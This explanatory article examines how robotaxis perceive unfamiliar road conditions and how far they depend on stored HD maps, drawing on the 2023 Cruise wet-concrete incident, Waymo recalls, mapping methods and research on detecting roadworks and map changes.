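# How self-driving cars handle road conditions and objects they have not met before, and how far they rely on stored streets

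## A robotaxi in wet concrete, and how a self-driving car knows the road

A self-driving car uses software to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Several companies run these cars as robotaxis, which are taxis with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has passed 200 million driverless miles, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Many robotaxis carry a detailed model of their streets that the company made beforehand, so people have long asked whether the cars respond to the road in front of them or just follow the stored model.

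On Tuesday 15 August 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, drove into a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco. *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco* (Mihalascu, 2023) places the site between Fillmore and Steiner Streets and reports that the car went only a short distance before its front wheels sank into fresh concrete. Nobody was inside. According to Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023), Rachel Gordon, a spokesperson for the city's public works department, told The New York Times that cones marked off the site and that workers with flags stood at each end of the block. She added that Cruise would have to pay for the repaving. The same article reports that Paul Harvey, a resident who photographed the car, told SFGATE that "it can't tell that it's freshly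 poured concrete".

It is unclear whether the car hit the traffic cones. The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future* says it "plowed through traffic cones". Gordon's description does not go that far, so the car may have driven through a gap in the cordon. Knocking cones over would be a much more basic failure than misjudging concrete.

Cruise said publicly that one of its cars "drove into a construction area and stopped in wet concrete", and that it had recovered the car and was in touch with the city. Autoblog (2023) noted that the company offered no explanation.

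So the fault could lie in at least three places. The car's stored map may have shown an open lane where the roadworks were. Its perception, the software that turns sensor data into objects, surfaces and free space, may have missed the cones and the flag workers, or classed the slab as finished road. Or the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, may have chosen badly even though perception was fairly accurate. These faults can also combine, since an out-of-date map should do little harm if perception detects the cones. Harvey guessed that perception was at fault, but he was a bystander, and the public record does not establish the cause.

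The circumstantial evidence is mixed. San Francisco (2023), in a motion filed with the state's utilities commission the day after the accident, described two earlier cases, on 17 May and 5 June, in which a driverless Cruise car entered a work zone and stopped only when a flag worker stepped in front of it. After the May encounter, the car circled the block and returned to the site twice more. The city mentions no wet concrete in either case, which suggests trouble with closed streets in general and not only with odd surfaces. SFist (2023) relayed a report by The Intercept that internal Cruise documents described cars failing to detect large holes in the road. That would point to a problem with perceiving the ground, although detecting a hole is different from detecting a wet slab.

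Companies do sometimes publish a cause. After a collision with a city bus in March 2023, Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, that its software could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles move. But a published cause can be imprecise. Waymo recalled its software in 2026 after its cars drove into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the system gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. This leaves open whether the fault was in planning, perception or both, even though Waymo has full access to its own logs.

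Cruise agreed that same month to halve its San Francisco fleet after a collision with a fire engine (Hetzner, 2023, *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis*). In October, California suspended Cruise's driverless testing permits after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian whom another car had already struck, according to Scientific American's *'Robo-Taxi Takeover' Hits Speed Bumps*. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

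### One frame of sensor data, from the street to the wheels

Waymo has described its system at length, and Cruise's had the same main parts. Suppose a car with such a system turns onto a block with cones across one lane, a flag worker at the corner and wet concrete beyond. Many times a second, its sensors produce a frame, which is everything they detect at one moment.

Cameras capture colour and texture, such as the orange of the cones, the lettering on a sign and the state of a traffic light. Waymo fits 29 cameras to each of its Jaguar cars. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and the computer uses millions of these pulses to build a three-dimensional outline of kerbs, cones and people. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow. The slab is harder to distinguish, since fresh concrete can be nearly as flat and grey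 as the finished road.

Perception then combines the three kinds of data over several frames to describe the scene, including the positions of cones and people and the free space between them. In the design set out in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network does this fast enough for split-second reactions. A vision-language model, trained on images and text together, runs alongside it to interpret unusual scenes. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes around it may be clear, so a system that checks only for free space would carry on, but the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. Wet concrete poses a similar problem, because the car should keep out even though nothing blocks its way. Waymo also found these models too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space on their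 own, so the rest of the system uses their output as a hint.

The car also has to work out where it is, which is called localisation. Satellite positioning is not enough, because tall buildings block the signal. Instead, the software matches sensor data to a high-definition (HD) map, a stored, centimetre-scale model of the street with its lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. The company makes this map before the car carries passengers there. Digital Trends reported that Cruise built its maps in-house and that its cars compared lidar data with them to find their position to the centimetre.

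Once the match succeeds, the software can overlay everything in the map on the live scene. The map then serves as a prior, the system's starting assumption about the road before it uses live sensor data. On this block the prior is that the lane is open, and a good system has to override it when it detects the cones. Waymo (2020) described software that compares live sensor data with the onboard map, detects that a road has changed, reroutes the car and shares the change with the rest of the fleet. The industry has long argued over whether robotaxis should rely on such maps at all.

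The next step, prediction, estimates where each moving thing may go, usually as several possible paths. The flag worker may stay on the corner or step into the road. Cruise's software failed at this step in the bus collision, wrongly predicting how the bus would move.

The planner uses all of this to choose a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. In Waymo's cars, separate software checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. This check guards against hazards that the system has registered in some form. If no part of the software has marked the slab as soft or the block as closed, the check treats a path straight across the slab as ordinary driving.

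Finally, a car can get remote assistance from people who answer its queries or suggest a path. This requires a working connection. On 11 August, four days before the concrete incident, ten Cruise cars stalled in the North Beach district, and the company blamed a music festival for using up the wireless bandwidth between the cars and their remote advisors. Remote assistance also usually requires a request from the car, and software that has classed wet concrete as road has no reason to send one. Cruise did not say whether anyone was in contact with the car before it sank.

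One network may do several of these steps. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end system, in which a single network turns camera images into driving commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between Tesla as modern AI and Waymo as a pile of handwritten rules is greatly exaggerated, and points to a Waymo research model that also turns raw camera data into planned paths. For its taxis, Waymo trains the parts together but keeps explicit lists of objects and road features between them. After an accident, an investigator can check whether the cones were on such a list. A pure end-to-end system may have no list to check, and there may be no clear answer as to whether perception or the planner failed.

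### Training data and rare events

Neural networks do most of this work. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the network's outputs fit the examples. For perception, an example might be a camera image together with the outline of every cone in it. For planning, it might be a stretch of recorded driving. Waymo at first relied heavily on recordings of human drivers and now has far more data from cars driving themselves. It also runs simulations using a world model, which predicts or generates how a scene unfolds. Simulation also allows closed-loop tests, in which the car's actions change what happens next. If the simulated car brakes, the traffic behind it reacts, whereas traffic in a replayed recording would continue as recorded.

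No set of examples covers everything, because there are very many kinds of event that are each rare but together are not. Engineers call these the long tail. If a thousand kinds of event each happened once in ten million miles, a motorist could drive for ten lifetimes without meeting a particular one, but would meet one of the thousand every 10,000 miles on average. A fleet that covered a million miles a week would meet a hundred of them weekly. Waymo reports that its cars, which drive millions of miles a week, deal with one-in-a-million events every week.

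A related term is out-of-distribution, which means unlike the data on which the system trained. This is different from being rare on the road. A company can stage or simulate an overturned lorry thousands of times, so that a rare event is well represented in the training data. Snow is common in Minneapolis but would be out-of-distribution for a network whose examples all came from Phoenix. Such inputs are dangerous because a network almost always gives some answer, and for a smooth grey surface between two kerbs that answer may well be "road". It is not public whether Cruise's training data contained any wet concrete.

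### Three places where a street can be stored

"Does the car remember the street?" is really a question about three different stores, and they behave differently when the street changes.

The HD map is the easiest to inspect, since an engineer can open it, find Golden Gate Avenue and read off the lanes. It is also quick to correct. VentureBeat (2019) reported that Cruise could detect changes such as construction and send updates to every car in its fleet within minutes. That makes it hard to explain why the car returned twice to the same work site in May 2023.

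A network's weights can also store information about particular streets, but nobody can look it up there as they could on a map. If the training data contains thousands of drives through one junction, the network may have learned how junctions work or just memorized that one, and it would drive well there either way. To tell which, researchers need a geographic split, a division of the data in which no test place lies near a training place. The possibility of memorized streets is easy to overlook when a company advertises that it does without maps. The Next Web contrasts Waymo's mapped approach with that of the London firm Wayve, whose system learns from driving data and does not rely on detailed maps, but doing without those maps does not show whether the network has memorized streets.

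Rules also limit where and when the car may drive. The places, speeds and weather in which a system has approval to drive are called its operational design domain. GM planned to keep its cars inside fixed boundaries and only on roads for which it had HD map data. Cruise (2022) told California's utilities commission that the state's motor vehicle department had just approved driverless service across all of San Francisco and had lifted earlier exclusions of steep hills and roundabouts. Such an exclusion is a form of stored knowledge about streets. A car barred from steep hills doesn't need to be able to drive on them. By August 2023 the approved area covered the whole city, so no geographic limit kept the car off Golden Gate Avenue.

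A Waymo recall from 2026 shows how one of these stores can make up for a gap in another. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. It had perceived the hazard but chosen the wrong action. That same day Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles off fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. The cars had new rules and an edited map, though to a passenger it could look as if they had learned about floods overnight. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy.

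## Mapping a street in advance and driving by the map

Waymo could keep its cars off flood-prone roads within a day because it had already mapped the streets they served. Such a map is one of the first things the company makes in a new city. In September 2026 it brought Jaguars with human drivers to Cincinnati to map the area, and Chris Bonelli of Waymo called the HD map "a key, first step in validating our technology in a new city", according to WVXU's *Waymo is bringing its self-driving vehicles to Cincinnati* (2026). Waymo planned to leave after the mapping and gave no date for a taxi service.

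### From survey drive to finished map

Waymo (2020) described how people first drive sensor-equipped cars down every street while lidar records the street's shape in three dimensions. One pass leaves gaps, because a parked lorry hides the kerb behind it and the lidar reaches only one side of a signpost. Brad Templeton, a consultant who has advised Google's self-driving team, explained in Robohub's *Robocars driving when the map is wrong* (2015) that scans from several lanes and directions give a better model. Repeat visits also let the software identify stationary objects that later move, such as parked cars.

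The software then has to join the scans. Each lidar sweep measures distances from the car, so to put two sweeps on the same map, the software must work out where the car was during each. Satellite positioning and wheel rotation give a first estimate, but small errors build up along the drive. A second pass may place a shopfront half a metre from where the first pass did. Shopfronts don't move, so at least one of the estimated car positions must be wrong. The software adjusts all the positions together until the overlapping scans match as closely as possible, without straying far from the motion the car measured. This is a very large calculation, but as Templeton points out, mapmakers, unlike a moving car, can give it as much time and computing power as they like.

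The result is a cloud of unlabelled points. Labelling identifies the lane lines, kerbs, crossings, stop signs and signals, and adds information that has no shape, such as speed limits. At Google, where Waymo began, computers and people went over the scans metre by metre, which took far more effort than Google Maps did, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014).

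Some labels depend on local law. San Francisco has "safety zones" where people get on and off buses and streetcars, and a driver passing a bus stopped beside one may not exceed 10 mph unless a sign says otherwise. Waymo marks these zones on its map. Other labels take judgement. Many shops have roller shutters and dropped kerbs that look like driveways, and the difference matters because a car may pull out of a real driveway.

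Waymo tests the finished map before releasing it to the fleet. Technicians spent about a year mapping Charlotte before Waymo began self-driving tests with a person behind the wheel, according to WFAE's *Waymo prepares for Charlotte launch as mapping work continues* (2026). Rich Harrington, a Waymo policy adviser, said that getting from mapping to a driverless service typically takes at least a year and "a lot of money", as FOX 5 D.C.'s *Waymo begins mapping in Northern Virginia amid autonomous vehicle push* reported.

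In Munich, where Waymo plans to start service in late 2027, the hand-driven cars that map the streets also collect data on local driving conditions (DeMattia, 2026, *Waymo Is Headed To Germany*). In the Fashion District of Los Angeles, Waymo's mapping cars recorded hundreds of mannequins outside shops, which software could mistake for pedestrians waiting to cross. Waymo uses recordings like these to train its networks as well as to make the map. A survey drive can therefore add knowledge of a city to both the map and the networks' weights, and the knowledge in the weights would remain if the map were deleted.

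### Finding the car on the map

To use the map, the car has to match its sensor data to it. Templeton outlined the usual method, a search for the best fit, in the comments under Templeton (2019), *Tesla also dismisses high-precision maps, again in disagreement with most teams*. A standard textbook version, iterative closest point, works like this:

1. Satellite positioning, the wheels and the motion sensors give a rough position and heading.
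2. The software lays the latest lidar scan over the map at that position.
3. It pairs each point in the scan with the nearest point on the map.
4. It finds the shift and rotation of the scan that bring the pairs closest together.
5. It pairs the points again from the new position, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

The quantity that it minimises in step 4 is the sum of the squared distances between the pairs:

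E(R, t) = Σ |R·pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²

Here pᵢ is a point in the scan, qᵢ is the map point paired with it, R is a rotation and t is a shift. The R and t that make E smallest give the car's heading and position on the map.

Suppose, in a one-dimensional example, that the satellite fix puts the car 3 metres from the kerb. The lidar measures 1.8 metres to the kerb, 2.3 metres to a signpost mapped half a metre behind the kerb, and 5.9 metres to a wall mapped 4 metres behind it. Subtracting the mapped distances puts the car 1.8, 1.8 and 1.9 metres from the kerb. The average of the three, 1.83 metres, gives the smallest sum of squared errors, less than 0.01, compared with 4.09 at the satellite fix. The software therefore moves its estimate 1.17 metres towards the kerb.

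If a wheelie bin is standing in the gutter, 0.9 metres from the lidar, the software may pair it with the kerb because the map has no bin. The average then drops to 1.6 metres, an error of 23 centimetres. To guard against this, matching software ignores pairs that fit much worse than the rest. The ignored points still matter because they may come from a pedestrian or a change to the street.

An ordinary satellite receiver is typically off by a few metres, even away from tall buildings. A traffic lane is only about three and a half metres wide, so this error can put the car in the wrong lane. Waymo has said that matching scans to the stored map locates its cars to within 10 centimetres, according to 9to5Google's *Elon Musk criticizes LIDAR & HD mapping from Waymo, self-driving competitors*. The method needs distinctive features to match. Between two smooth, straight walls, the scan fits the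 map almost equally well a metre further along, so the car has to rely on its wheels and motion sensors to tell how far along it is until it reaches a doorway or a sign.

### What the car no longer has to find

Once the car has located itself on the map, its software can look up much of what it would otherwise have to work out while driving. The simplest example is the road's permanent layout, including lanes, merges and crossings that a bend or a lorry may hide from the sensors. In 2011 Chris Urmson, then technical lead of Google's project, described mapping in advance as a way to "bootstrap some common sense into the car", as Scientific American's *Hands-Off Training* reported.

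The map also records traffic rules, including those that apply to other drivers. If a car approaches from a side street too fast to stop, Waymo's software can react early because the map shows that the other driver has a stop sign. The map can also show which traffic light applies to which lane, which a camera can't tell from the colours alone. In Templeton's example, the camera picks up three green lights and one red at the same junction, and the map shows that the red one is a turn signal for the left lane only.

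Some features of a road are hard to measure with sensors. Templeton mentions potholes, bumps and the shape of the surface. If the map records the shape of a dip, the car can work out the depth of a puddle there from its length. In his example, a puddle three metres long must be 10 centimetres deep. A camera alone captures mostly reflections from the water. A map can also help confirm what the network detects, because a detected stop sign is much more likely to be real if the map has one in the same place.

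The risk is that the car comes to depend on the map for things it should be able to detect. In 2014, Google's cars depended on it in this way for traffic lights. Their cameras could read a light's colour, but the software could identify that a light was there only from the map, so a car would not have stopped for a new light installed overnight. It would still have slowed or stopped for any traffic its sensors detected.

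### The case against stored maps

John Leonard, a roboticist at MIT, was an early critic. He admired Google's cars, but said in 2011 that building maps in advance and having people pick out the stop signs was "very different than turning a robot loose autonomously in the world". Much of his own work was on simultaneous localisation and mapping, in which a robot builds its map as it travels.

The argument reached a wide audience in 2014 through two articles by the journalist Lee Gomes. He opened the first, in MIT Technology Review, by asking who would buy a self-driving car that "couldn't drive itself in 99 percent of the country". In the second, in Slate, he warned that "keeping a gigantic database of maps current is vastly difficult" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2014).

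Tesla made criticism of high-precision maps part of its sales pitch. At an investor event in April 2019, Elon Musk, its chief executive, called them a "really bad idea" and said a system dependent on them becomes "extremely brittle". Tesla had briefly tried high-precision lane lines and dropped them. In June 2020 Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, told a research workshop that cars with such maps are "on rails", according to Electrek's *Tesla admits its approach to self-driving is harder* (2020). He said Tesla's cars approach every junction as if for the first time.

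Musk and Karpathy were selling a rival product, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make them wrong. A bigger problem is that the critics treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence: that the car cannot drive on an unmapped street, that it makes mistakes when its maps go out of date, and that mapping a whole country costs too much.

Urmson conceded in 2011 that an out-of-date map could be a problem. If a transport department shifted the lanes half a lane's width to the left and changed nothing else, he said, it "would probably confuse the car today".

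Templeton replied that a changed street is a problem only for the first car to reach it, since that car can report the change to the others. His rough estimate assumed that road authorities log 99% of construction zones in advance, 90% of the cars that meet the rest have a passenger who can help, and 99% of the empty ones have a data connection. A car would then reach one zone in 100,000 with no warning and no help. If it could still find its own way 99.9% of the time, it would fail to get through one zone in 100 million.

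These inputs were guesses, and Templeton invited readers to change them. A more serious problem is that his estimate only counts cars that detect a problem. He assumed that no car would drive into cones or a flag worker just because they weren't on the map. Eight years later, a Cruise car drove past flag workers into wet concrete. His estimate would leave out that failure because the car didn't give up.

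Karpathy said that building lidar maps for millions of cars everywhere would be "extremely expensive", and that keeping them current would be even harder. In 2014 Google had mapped only a few thousand of the millions of miles of road in the United States. Templeton answered in *Are today's challenges of making robocars dealbreakers?* that even then mapping a road cost a tiny fraction of the cost of building and maintaining it, and that better software would need fewer people to check its work.

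The record so far supports Templeton on cities. Waymo was in 14 of them by September 2026, according to WVXU. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in a 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that Waymo took about eight years to go from its first driverless operation to public riders in four cities, and then opened four more in a single day. Tesla has grown slowly without HD maps. By July 2026 its robotaxis had reached only a handful of cities and had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor on board, according to a Reuters report carried by CTV News (2026). The same report said Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March.

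This shows that maps haven't stopped Waymo from growing, and that doing without them hasn't been enough to make Tesla grow quickly. Whether anyone could afford to map every country lane is a separate question. A robotaxi company may never need to, because few people hail taxis there, but a carmaker selling to private owners would.

### Whether Waymo's cars need the map

The claim that the car cannot drive an unmapped street is the hardest to check. Templeton's best-known answer is that a car that can drive without a map can also make one. To drive a new street safely, the software must work out the lanes, signs and signals as it goes, and if it saves the result, it has a map for next time. He thinks it would be foolish to throw that map away, as long as the car can cope when the street has changed.

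That is a good argument for keeping maps, but it doesn't show that cars with maps could drive without them. Mapmakers have several scans to work from, as much computing time as they need, and people to correct mistakes. A company could therefore make excellent maps and still have cars that can't drive on unmapped streets.

The lack of taxis on unmapped streets doesn't show whether the cars need a map to drive there. They may be able to manage without one, with the company choosing not to carry passengers until it has mapped the streets.

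In 2011, Scientific American reported that Google's self-driving cars could not function unless a person had first driven and mapped the route. By 2014, Google said that its cars could identify almost all unmapped stop signs, though a car might drive slowly and with extra caution at an unmapped four-way stop, and it still depended on the map for traffic lights.

Waymo's account from August 2026 makes the map sound useful but not essential. The company described it as "another input", comparable to a sensor, and said that it helps in poor visibility and on complicated roads and frees the computer to focus on what is new. Waymo also said that maps "jump-start" its validation, the work of showing that the car is safe enough, so that it can offer driverless rides from its first trip in a city. But Waymo was describing its own product, and it did not say whether the car could drive without a map.

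EMMA, a Waymo research model that plans paths from raw camera data, also works out the layout of the road, according to Understanding AI. So Waymo has had software that can find the road for itself, although its taxis don't use it. Dolgov said that a system of this type drives "pretty darn well" in normal conditions but is "orders of magnitude" short of what a driverless taxi needs. Asked about new countries, he said that Waymo could not just move its San Francisco driving system to London. He said it would need local data, specialisation and validation, and didn't mention maps.

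Waymo's cars could probably follow many ordinary streets without a map, but the company chooses not to let them do so with passengers. The evidence for this is thin. Waymo could settle the question by running its current software without the map, in simulation or with a person at the wheel, and publishing how often it went wrong on simple streets and at complicated junctions.

Even then, the answer would depend on what failure rate is acceptable. Templeton suggested that a car needs to get its lane right 99.99999% of the time with a map, but that 99.9% might do for the occasional mile where the lanes have changed. If those are success rates per mile, the first means one failure in 10 million miles and the second one in a thousand. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so it would fail about once every two and a half weeks at the first rate and about 4,000 times a week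 at the second. A test drive of a few miles would almost certainly show no failures at either rate.

### Driving with a lighter map

Some designers have tried to do without the expensive parts of a map. In 2018 researchers at MIT built MapLite, a system that used only the simple road lines of OpenStreetMap, a free map made by volunteers. The map and satellite positioning gave the general direction, and lidar found the edges of the road ahead. The car steered for a point within its sensor range and picked a new one as it moved. This worked on quiet country roads, which have few lanes or signals. MapLite showed that a car can follow a road without a centimetre-scale map, but it didn't address the harder parts of city driving.

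Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies camera systems to carmakers, uses ordinary drivers' cars to survey roads. The cars send back short descriptions of the lane markings, signs and landmarks they pass, at about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, and Mobileye's software merges these into a map. This addresses much of the concern about cost and should also keep the map current on busy roads. It does less about dependence on maps, because the cars still drive with a stored one.

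Tesla relies less on maps, but it has never done entirely without them. In the 2020 talk where he criticised HD maps, Karpathy said that Tesla also builds maps and combines them with what the cameras detect. These maps are not accurate to the centimetre, so the car can't steer by them. Later that year, Templeton described them as abstract at most locations and mentioned speculation that Tesla stores more about certain troublesome junctions.

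Most of Tesla's experience comes from customers who use its software as driver assistance, on streets that nobody has mapped for the car in advance. This is evidence that a car can drive without an HD map. But a human driver is there to catch the mistakes, and Dolgov argues that driver assistance requires drastically less reliability than a driverless car does.

Tesla's robotaxis have no such driver to fall back on, and their service relies on a different kind of local knowledge, stored in its operating rules. Before the Austin launch in June 2025, Musk announced a geofence, a fixed boundary that the cars may not cross, though he had once said that a system which needs one isn't real self-driving. Electrek reported that he also said the cars would not take a junction "unless we are highly confident" about it, and would take another route instead. Someone at Tesla therefore had to decide which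 junctions were good enough.

Tesla's driverless Robotaxi area in Austin had grown to about 288 square miles by the end of August 2026, from about 20 at launch, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands driverless Robotaxi geofence in Austin* (2026). Every route had to stay entirely inside it. Musk had called the technology "a general solution that works anywhere". When analysts asked in July 2026 why it was still spreading one city at a time, Tesla executives cited local regulation and problems with software and operations.

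It is less clear whether Tesla also surveys its service areas. In 2025 the fan site Tesla Oracle, in *Tesla is mapping Austin, Texas for Robotaxi service and Cybertruck FSD*, reported company cars driving around Austin with equipment on their roofs. Despite the headline, the site only guessed that one device was lidar or a mapping tool. Road to Autonomy's *Field Report* is better evidence because it describes a visit to a Tesla depot in Austin that was full of vehicles fitted with lidar for "ground truth validation".

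Tesla's taxis estimate distance from camera images, and engineers use a lidar on the roof to check those estimates against a trusted measurement, called ground truth. They can do this without storing a map in the taxi, so the lidar does not prove that Tesla has gone back on its principles. The same scans could be used to build an HD map, though, and repeated drives through one city may also leave traces of its streets in a network's weights.

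The regulator, NHTSA, may know more. In July 2025 it sent Tesla questions about the Austin service, and Tesla answered in meetings later that month. Tesla asked for confidential treatment, and no public version of its answers was available when Bloomberg's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported on the exchange that August.

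## Noticing that a street has changed: roadworks and closures

An HD map shows a street as it was on the day of the survey. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) measured how quickly such maps go out of date, using five months of driving data from the fleet of Argo AI, the self-driving company where they did the work. They divided each city into squares 30 metres across and counted those where the lane layout or a pedestrian crossing had changed. Pittsburgh had the highest rate, about 7 squares in every 1,000, while Palo Alto had fewer than 1 in every 1,000.

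The count covers only lasting changes, such as new paint. Lambert and Hays left out lanes that road crews had closed temporarily, though such closures are far more common in cities. A robotaxi has to handle both kinds of change, which require different software.

### Comparing the road with the map

Localisation software ignores sensor readings that fit the map badly. Those misfits are where a search for changes begins. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RTMap*, set out one way to do it. Their system, built at Alibaba's delivery company Cainiao, works with lane dividers, road edges and crossings:

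1. A satellite fix places the car to within a few metres, and the software loads the surrounding piece of the map.
2. A neural network receives the camera images and a list of everything the map shows nearby. The list also has some blank entries.
3. The network searches the images for each mapped item. If it finds the item, it records a match. If its confidence stays low, it marks the item as outdated.
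4. It fills the blank entries with items that appear in the images but not on the map.
5. The software calculates the car's position from the matched items alone.

A crossing that no longer exists but is still on the stored map can make the car's position estimate less accurate. Leaving out outdated map items cut the average sideways error from 16.3 to 12.5 centimetres.

An item may also be missing from the images because a bus is covering it. Du and colleagues leave the task of telling such cases from real changes to future work. For now, a server combines reports from several drives, so later reports gradually outweigh one caused by a temporary obstruction.

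Companies differ in what they do with a car's report. Waymo's *Building maps for self driving car* (2016) describes cars sending changes to a mapping team, which corrected the map and sent it to the fleet. By 2020 a car could also alert Waymo's operations centre and the other cars directly, which is faster but also spreads false alarms to every car. The mapmaker HERE waits for cars' reports to agree, and its confidence rises with the number of cars that report the same thing. In an example from HERE's *How location reasoning helps AI agents make reliable real-world decisions*, several cars detected a second sign that a crew had added below an existing one to divert lorries, and the corrected map went out in under 24 hours. A day is quick for a new sign but too slow for roadworks that start at nine in the evening and finish before dawn.

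Kodiak's *Navigating construction* points out that people can rescue a stuck robotaxi fairly easily and route the others around the roadworks, whereas a driverless lorry on a motorway has to drive through them. Kodiak's lorries therefore switch to steering by the lane markings when they detect a new work zone, and update the map as they drive.

### How well software detects a real change

Lambert and Hays collected 1,043 recordings from six North American cities, averaging 54 seconds each. More than 200 contained a real change to the street. Because real changes are hard to find, the researchers kept these for testing and made fake ones for training. They left the recordings as they were and edited the map, for example by deleting a crossing, adding a cycle lane or changing the colour of a line. They then trained a neural network to detect whether the front camera's image matched the map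 drawn from the same viewpoint.

The main model was 84% accurate on fake changes and 72% accurate on real ones, where guessing would score 50%. In the real scenes, it detected 67% of those that had changed and correctly recognized 78% of the others as unchanged.

Another of their results helps to explain the drop. They trained a version that received the map but no camera images. It also scored 84% on the fake changes, but only 54% on the real ones. This version couldn't compare the map with the road, so it had learned what an edited map looks like, for instance that its crossings are less symmetrical. A high score on fake changes is therefore weak evidence that a system checks its map against the street.

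Even 72% is far too low for use in a car. Lambert and Hays estimate that a car has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of meeting a changed square at any given moment, so at their model's error rates it would raise roughly 6,000 false alarms for every real change it caught.

Later work hasn't closed the gap. Du and colleagues used the same collection to test for added and removed crossings. Their system averaged 57.4%, against 54.1% for the original method, and caught just under half of the changes. The test was narrower, so the result can't be compared with the 72%, but it is close to guessing. *M3TR* (2024) notes that other systems trained on altered maps also do significantly worse on real changes, and *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes reliably detecting every local change as an open problem. These are research models with small training sets, so a company with thousands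 of cars may do much better.

### Recognising a work zone

Lambert and Hays argued that object detection should handle temporary closures, because cones and barriers are objects, which perception systems already look for. This only works if the system can recognise roadworks, and public driving data contained very few examples to train it on.

*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) presents 7,416 images of more than 5,000 work zones in 18 US cities, with labels for 15 kinds of object, from cones to arrow boards. It first tests two open-vocabulary detectors, which are models meant to find any object that a user names. They scored 2.9 and 4.2 on average precision, a measure out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer mistakes. An older type of detector scored about 30 after training on the new images, which is much better but still leaves many objects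 undetected.

Roadworks also vary from place to place. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on labelled images from one city and tried to adapt it to the other cities in their study without new labels. It scored 14 points lower on barricades than a detector trained with labels from every city, and 21 points lower on the upright striped panels that mark lane edges. The network stores what it learns about one city's barriers in its weights, and that knowledge doesn't fully transfer to other cities, even in the same country.

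Signs, which have 360 different wordings in the collection, are even harder. A standard text reader got 13% of the words right on small, distant signs, and about a third when that part of the image was enlarged. In one sequence a worker holds up a "STOP" sign and then turns it to "SLOW" once a lorry has passed, so a car that has detected both the worker and the sign still has to keep reading the sign. Nearly all the images show daylight and good weather, although much motorway work happens at night.

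Newer general-purpose models recognise the objects but often choose a bad path. In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models ROADWork images and asked for the car's path over the next few seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a path that ran into an obstacle in 17.4% of cases, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so in 21.6%. The models tended to reason from familiar things such as traffic lights and pedestrians, and overlooked the cones that marked the way through. This reliance on the familiar is also a prior, but it is stored in the model's weights, so a car without an HD map can have the same problem.

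Jiang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model. When trained only on recorded paths, it had a collision rate of 14.7%. The rate fell to 7.0% when they added written reasons for each manoeuvre, such as moving left because cones close the right lane, and rewarded the model when its path matched the direction in its written output. The tests used replayed recordings from cities that were also in the training data, so the result doesn't show how the model would do in a new city. *WZPlanner* (2026) provides a closed-loop test with 76 simulated work zones in three kinds of weather.

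### Weighing a cone against the map

Once perception reports a cone, the software has to weigh that report against a map that shows an open lane. Bayes' rule gives the standard method. The odds that the lane is closed, after a sighting, are the odds before it multiplied by how much likelier the sighting is if the lane is closed:

odds after = odds before × P(sighting | closed) / P(sighting | open)

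Suppose, for illustration, the odds are 999 to 1 that a mapped lane is open, and a car is 200 times more likely to see a cone if the lane is closed. After one sighting, the odds of closure are 200 to 999, a chance of about 17%. A second, independent sighting multiplies the odds by 200 again, to 40,000 to 999, a chance of about 98%.

| Evidence | Odds, closed to open | Chance that the lane is closed |
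|---|---|---|
| Map only | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| One sighting | 200 : 999 | 17% |
| Two independent sightings | 40,000 : 999 | 98% |
| Two sightings, the second only 3 times likelier if closed | 600 : 999 | 38% |
| Two sightings, the second equally likely either way | 200 : 999 | 17% |

The bottom two rows show what happens when the sightings aren't independent. Suppose the "cone" is really an orange litter bin on the pavement. A tenth of a second later the camera will capture the same bin, and the network will probably make the same mistake. The second sighting is about as likely with the lane open as with it closed, so the chance of a closure should stay at 17%. Software that treated the two frames as independent would put the chance at 98%, and at nearly 100% after a few more frames, even though the lane is open.

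A lidar detection or a flag worker at the kerb is better evidence that a street has changed than another frame from the same camera. A second car of the same make adds only limited evidence, because it runs the same network and may mistake the same bin for a cone.

Cars in the same fleet can miss the same closure or get stuck because of the same rule. One evening in April 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco drove into a closed road by a Highway 101 on-ramp and pulled over in an area blocked by cones. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024), the company said the car couldn't reroute because its only other path was the freeway, where its cars then went only with a human driver. Other vehicles, some driven by people, followed it in, until six Waymos were stuck there. Most of the line was there because of the first car, so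 its length was not good evidence that the road was open.

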